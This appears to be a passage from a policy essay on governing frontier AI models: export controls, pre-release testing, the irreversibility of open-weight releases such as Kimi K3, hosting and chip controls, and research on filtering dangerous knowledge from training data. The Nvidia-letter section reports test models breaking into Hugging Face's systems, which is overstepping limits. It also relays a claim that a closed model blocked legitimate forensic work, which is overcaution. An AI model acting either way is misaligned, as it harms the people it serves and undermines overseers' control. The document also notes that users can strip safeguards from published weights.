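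Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of a technology that export law can cover. But a customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 never receives the weights. The government could rely on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. It would still have to show that answering a prompt releases the model.

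*Harvard Law Review* gives several reasons for doubt. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. The government might reply that distillation lets users extract some of a model's ability from its answers. But the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, even though a skilled person can, with much work, recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make disclosing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make providing a model's answers one either.

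Rozenshtein considers the order somewhat stronger and calls its legal framework plausible. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. This would support controlling certain answers. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also mentions a bill that the House passed in January to extend export law to remote access. Its supporters evidently doubted that existing law was enough.

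The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it. The legal doubts had made little practical difference by then because Anthropic had already complied. A court can eventually stop an unlawful order, but a government may be able to keep a model offline for two weeks even if it would lose the case.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

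A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of both the file and the service, so a rule about publication has to apply before the weights are released. Such a rule would bind a handful of companies. By contrast, in the 1970s and 1980s any researcher who wrote a paper on ciphers could decide whether to publish it, and the NSA got only a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American export rule on weights, which created a category of controlled exports called ECCN 4E091. The category covered the closed weights of models trained with more than about 10^26 operations, the threshold given in a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. The rule did not restrict publication and, as Gomes explains, excluded models whose weights the developer had released. No model was known to have passed the threshold when the rule came out.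 Grok 3, the first that Epoch AI thinks did so, appeared a month later.

The exclusion meant that a company could need a licence to send its weights to one firm in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. Reddie attributes the exclusion to the fact that nobody can contain a file's distribution after publication. That is a good reason not to require licences for copies of a public file, but not a reason to avoid requiring one before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. A stronger reason for the exclusion is that requiring a licence to publish would have invited a free-speech challenge like Bernstein's.

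In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule two days before companies had to start complying, so there was little chance to see whether it worked. A year later, the Commerce Department therefore had no category for model weights that it could apply to Fable 5. Restoring the rule would not fully solve that problem, because a control on moving weights abroad doesn't clearly cover people who use them remotely.

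Unlike the old munitions law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials writing a new rule to weigh how far a technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development at home, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean (2025) applies these tests in *AI Export Controls* and finds that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. If foreign developers can match a model within months, the first test alone makes a long-lasting control hard to justify.

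Most American controls on AI have instead concerned chips, the input that keeps models expensive to reproduce. Chip makers and their customers have to comply, and the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Smuggling, renting computers abroad or the growth of a Chinese chip industry can undermine the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser call them a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions, though it might have narrowed faster without them. Cremean expects marginal short-term benefits at best. Encryption had no comparable input to restrict, because any home computer could run a strong cipher. But even perfect chip controls would only make new models more expensive to build, not protect weights that already exist.

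### Testing before release

Officials can also ask to examine a model before release, while the developer can still change or withhold it. In the United States, this depends on the companies' cooperation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government testing, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which first agreed in 2024.

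President Trump expanded the system on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. His executive order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what score makes a system a "covered frontier model". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stresses that the order authorises no compulsory licensing or clearance.

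The administration finished the detailed framework in August but still hadn't published it in October. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who have discussed it with officials. Those people told the Wall Street Journal that the framework asks developers of closed American models to submit any with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing, but exempts open-weight models from American companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Developers and officials may disagree about which models are state of the art.

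The testing is formally voluntary, but developers are under pressure to take part. They had just seen what happened to Fable 5, and executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised a safety concern afterwards. OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration completed the framework.

Other governments have gone further. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess risks, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The act relaxes some requirements for open models, but not for those it classes as posing systemic risk. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the government before offering a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than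 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that an industry can keep moving fast under review. But the review is partly concerned with political content, so it may not reveal much about a model's hacking ability.

Foreign governments can sometimes test an open-weight model before its weights are published, if the developer first offers it as a service. The British and American institutes released their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. But neither institute had authority over Moonshot, so they could warn defenders but could not delay publication.

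The American exemption for open-weight models has some justification. Testing most of these models for hacking ability would achieve little, since they rarely do anything that an earlier model couldn't. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that they promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses, and that banning them would be a terrible idea, but it argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

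However, the framework already limits testing to models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The exemption therefore matters only if an American open-weight model reaches that level, which is when a mistake would be hardest to correct. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards on its own servers within three weeks of the Amazon report, but a developer can't repair a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the government applied the same threshold to open and closed models, nearly all open-weight developers would still be free from testing, and the government could test any open-weight model that reached the threshold.

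## What can be controlled after weights leak or are released

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four. The largest had 65 billion weights and took up about 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap external disk. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that carried the weights or tools for fetching them. But the link used BitTorrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down.

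Users soon made the models easier to run and to change. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest LLaMA on an Apple laptop. Three days later, a team at Stanford presented Alpaca, the same model fine-tuned on answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Meta kept some legal control, because LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use and respectable companies had reason to obey it. In July Meta published its successor, Llama 2, under a licence that most businesses could accept.

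The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how quickly a developer can lose control of its weights, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a dangerous model leaks. LLaMA was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released 11 days later, and nobody has shown that the leak caused serious harm.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 was deliberate and much better organised. The company published the weights with a technical report and some of the software it had used. Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) lists the companies that offered the model on the first day, including the cloud companies Baseten, Fireworks, Together, Nebius and DigitalOcean, and Dell, which offered it for businesses to run on their own servers.

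To withdraw K3, someone would have to find and delete every copy. Nobody has a list of them, and a copy works without contacting Moonshot. Soon after the release, the model's Hugging Face page showed about 2,850 downloads. Suppose each was a separate copy, and a government had a 99.9% chance of finding and deleting any one of them. Its chance of deleting them all would be:

0.999^2850 ≈ 6%

Anyone with a single surviving copy could distribute the weights again. Modified versions make it even harder to find every copy. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that people have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

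People on different sides of this debate agree that release is irreversible. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia organised against restrictions, concedes that the developer loses control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, makes the same point. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove the safeguards built into a published model.

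Up to this point, K3 is in the same position as PGP in the 1990s, but the two differ in what people need in order to use a copy.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Most people who download K3 can't run it because it doesn't fit in their computer's memory, whereas anyone who downloaded PGP could use it the same day on the same computer.

At 16 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, and at 8 bits 2.8 terabytes, but neither version exists. In a discussion on Hugging Face, *BF16 when?*, users explain that Moonshot prepared the model for 4-bit weights during training and released only that version. The format, MXFP4, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits:

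2.8 × 10^12 × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10^12 bytes

The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parts of the model use more bits. Downloading them takes only a few hours on a fast connection, but few machines have enough memory to hold them:

| Machine | Memory | Can it hold K3? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Mac Studio, largest version | 0.5 terabytes | No |
| Server with eight Nvidia A100 chips | 0.64 terabytes | No |
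| Server with eight Nvidia H200 chips | 1.13 terabytes | No |
| Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | 2.3 terabytes | Yes |

Users can connect several smaller servers or compress the weights further. At 2.5 bits per weight, K3 shrinks to about 875 gigabytes and fits on the H200 server, though it loses some accuracy.

K3 needs less computation to run than its size suggests. According to Moonshot AI, its layers contain 896 blocks of weights called experts, of which only 16 work on any one token. About 104 billion weights are therefore active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so a server has to keep all of them in memory to run fast.

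Someone without such a server could store the weights on a solid-state drive and read the active ones for each token. At 4.25 bits each, the 104 billion active weights take up about 55 gigabytes, and a fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second. Each token would take about eight seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take more than two hours. A hacking attempt that used a million tokens would take three months. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would speed this up, but probably not enough for serious work.

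One user quoted by Latent Space guessed that a server with eight B300 chips would cost about $500,000. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Renting is much cheaper for a short job. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server would cost $960 a day. The criminal syndicate in RAND's third security level could rent one for almost three years on its $1 million budget.

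For most users, paying a hosting company per token is even cheaper. A host spreads the cost of its servers over many customers, and each time a chip reads weights from memory, it can use them on several customers' text at once. China's state news agency reported that K3, through its developer's own service, cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5 (Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026)).

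So the running cost won't keep a determined group from using K3, but it leads most users to rely on someone else's machines. The owners of those machines can refuse customers and keep records, which gives governments an opportunity for control that they never had with encryption.

### How long running costs remain a barrier

The cost of running K3 itself should fall fairly slowly. Gomes cites an estimate that AI hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, a $500,000 server would take about 13 years to fall to $5,000, the price of a good personal computer.

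The cost of running a model of equal ability falls much faster, because developers keep finding ways to make smaller models do the same work. In Gomes's example, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. If the price of K3's abilities fell at the same rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $50 in a year and $3 in two. It may fall more slowly, since the rate varies widely between tasks.

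Small models already run on modest machines. Latent Space describes a ten-year-old office computer without a graphics card that ran a compressed 35-billion-weight Qwen model at 5 to 10 tokens a second, using 26 gigabytes of memory. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a good graphics card took less than a year to match the frontier, so the computers people already own may run something as capable as K3 before the end of the decade.

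That requires someone to publish the smaller model. But the release of K3 makes this easier, because anyone with enough hardware can distil K3's skills into a smaller model.

### Controls on downloads, hosts and buyers

Governments can still act against the companies that distribute a published model, run it or buy services based on it.

| Control | Whom it can stop | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
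| Removal from download sites | Casual users, and firms that want a lawful source | People who have a copy or know another source |
| Rules for hosting companies | Customers of hosts within the government's reach | Customers of foreign hosts, and people who run their own copy |
| Procurement bans | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Limits on renting or using many chips | Large operations | Small operations, and owners of chips that no rule covers |
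| Sanctions on the developer | The developer's suppliers and business partners | People who already have the weights |

Removing a model from a popular site makes it harder to find and may discourage people who were only curious. Hugging Face, an American company, would probably obey a US government order that survived a challenge in court. But K3's page also links to ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, and the LLaMA leak showed that people can distribute weights without any site.

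Rules for hosts would affect far more people. Lawfare reported in September that one proposal in Washington would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models, but it also recommends that policymakers look to the firms that provide access. A host can watch for customers who use a model to try to break into computers, then close those customers' accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. The rules would be less effective against customers who rent a bare server and load their own copy of K3, because the cloud company may not know what they are running.

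Moonshot AI's licence for K3 still gives it some power over companies that host the model. Anyone may copy, modify and sell K3, but a company that hosts models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. The rule is meant to make money, not to prevent misuse. It can work because large hosts are easy to identify and find, and have something to lose in court. Criminals can ignore it, and the licence exempts companies that use K3 only internally.

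American officials have so far preferred procurement bans to a general ban on Chinese models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Procurement bans can keep a model that officials distrust away from government data, but they do little about hacking by criminals, who aren't government contractors. Amodei makes a similar objection to banning American businesses from using Chinese models, saying that the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

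### Counting chips instead of copies

Published weights are like encryption in that inspectors could never count the copies of a file. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check how many uranium centrifuges a country declares, because centrifuges are machines that take up space in a building. Gomes doubts that any one country's restrictions could contain published weights.

Gomes proposes controlling the chips that run large models, which have more in common with centrifuges than weights do. Built-in features would prove what kind of work the chips are doing and limit the computing power available for work they can't verify. An international body with a role similar to the IAEA's would oversee the system. Gomes argues that only restricting access to models may push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and other options that nobody can monitor.

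The proposal has serious weaknesses, several of which Gomes acknowledges. Chips already in use lack these features, no system yet exists for checking millions of them, and a chip that reports on its owner threatens privacy. The proposal would also miss any model small enough to run on a ten-year-old office computer. Chip controls are better suited to stopping someone from running thousands of copies of K3 than to stopping them from running one.

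A simpler control on large-scale use already exists. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a new Commerce Department regulation that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing. Chinese companies can no longer freely avoid the chip controls by renting the same chips abroad. The rule may slow the use of existing open-weight models and the training of the next one, but it does not target a criminal who rents a single server outside China.

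### Sanctions on a foreign developer

After K3's release, the Trump administration considered punishing Chinese developers for distilling American models. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". One option was to add the developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese developer to the list because of distillation.

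The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, and its models might have been better otherwise, but it didn't stop Americans from downloading them.

An earlier Lawfare article, from June, argued that this weakness comes from the design of the Entity List, sanctions and criminal prosecutions. These tools restrict what a developer can obtain but don't change its reasons for publishing weights. While Washington debated penalties, Chinese cities were offering developers rewards, including computing vouchers.

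Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a developer such as Moonshot. Hosts that need a licence agreement with Moonshot would then have to drop K3 or break the law, and many other companies would probably avoid the model to be safe. However, the law behind most American sanctions doesn't let the president block the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films, and no court has decided whether weights qualify. Even a valid order would not affect someone who already has K3 and never deals with Moonshot.

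### Models that never learned the dangerous part

Before release, developers can try to keep a model from acquiring the knowledge it would need to answer certain requests, and this protection can last after release. With ordinary safeguards, developers train the model to refuse those requests, but it still has the knowledge to answer them.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the subject, but about as well on unrelated questions. They also resisted relearning the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with other kinds of safeguards could withstand.

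Filtering therefore raises the modification cost, which is normally the weak point of an open-weight model. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to collect the right texts and pay for further training. The protection isn't complete, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The experiment also used models several hundred times smaller than K3, and a larger model might work out more of what its developers had left out.

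Another approach lets the model learn everything but tries to confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a developer can choose which weights each piece of training data changes, and later delete the weights that hold the unwanted material. The developer could keep the full model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. Amodei cites more recent research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising for open-weight models.

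These methods seem better suited to biology than to hacking. Few users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a general-purpose model can do without it. But finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, which many customers pay for. Filtering also works only if every developer that publishes an equally capable model does it, by choice or because a government requires it.

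### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia and its co-signatories published their letter on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced K3. By September more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed it. The signatories concede that release is irreversible but argue that prohibition is still the wrong response. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can adapt. They also argue that outsiders can examine an open model for faults that might stay hidden in a closed one, and that one failure can affect everyone if they all depend on a few closed models.

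The June shutdown of Fable 5 supports the last of these arguments. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, found support for the first in a July accident, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. He said that a closed model had blocked essential forensic work, while an open-weight model helped contain the intrusion. Huang has a commercial stake in open models, but his claim is plausible, since a filter that blocks help with hacking could also obstruct someone investigating a break-in.

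The letter concedes the risk but is weaker on what to do about it. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is a reasonable rule for a model offered as a service, but if the weights have been published, it may be too late to act by the time harm is demonstrated.

Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He denied that the company had ever advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears defence will take far longer than attack.

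Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All three would take effect before release. Testing bears most directly on published weights, and he accepts that it would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

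Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, among others, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models. Amodei admits that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition but says that was never his aim. The New York Times, as summarised by Latent Space, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had quietly lobbied officials for restrictions on open models, especially Chinese ones. That report doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's statement that he doesn't support a ban, since he does support lesser restrictions.

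Amodei's proposal could still rule out some releases. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass a safety test because its developer can filter requests and watch for misuse, while an open-weight model with the same ability might fail because users can remove its safeguards. Unless methods such as filtering training data improve, mandatory testing could therefore prevent the release of the most capable open-weight models without banning open-weight models as a category. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous those models are, which Amodei wants to determine by testing.

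### Whether China will restrict releases

The most capable open-weight models now come from China, so the Chinese government has more influence than any other government over which models are released next. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights. It must therefore have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable.

These releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, customers and investment, and put Chinese technology into products around the world. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the past year, according to Xinhua. Cheung and Wang add that open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers elsewhere improve the models and Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to them. An engineer at Zhipu told them that publishing the weights changes little for China's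 security, because few people have enough computing power to threaten the country with such a model, and the United States, which does, already has better ones. This argument depends on the models remaining expensive to run.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, since it already monitors Chinese internet users closely. He thinks hacking is a more likely reason. In July he heard President Xi Jinping's call for openness alongside a call for security and control, and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

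China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The options included barring public release. Chinese legal scholars have proposed a tiered system in which companies could publish basic models after a simple filing, would need a security review for frontier models, and would generally have to keep the most sensitive ones closed.

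On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

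The details are less restrictive than that suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that open-source releases would get simplified licensing. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through online services. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of the even larger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the public consultation was still open.

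The Chinese draft has one advantage over the American rule of January 2025, which let companies publish weights without a licence. Companies in China apparently have to register before they publish, so officials can object in time. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so its final version would leave K3 and K3.1 Pro as available as they are now.
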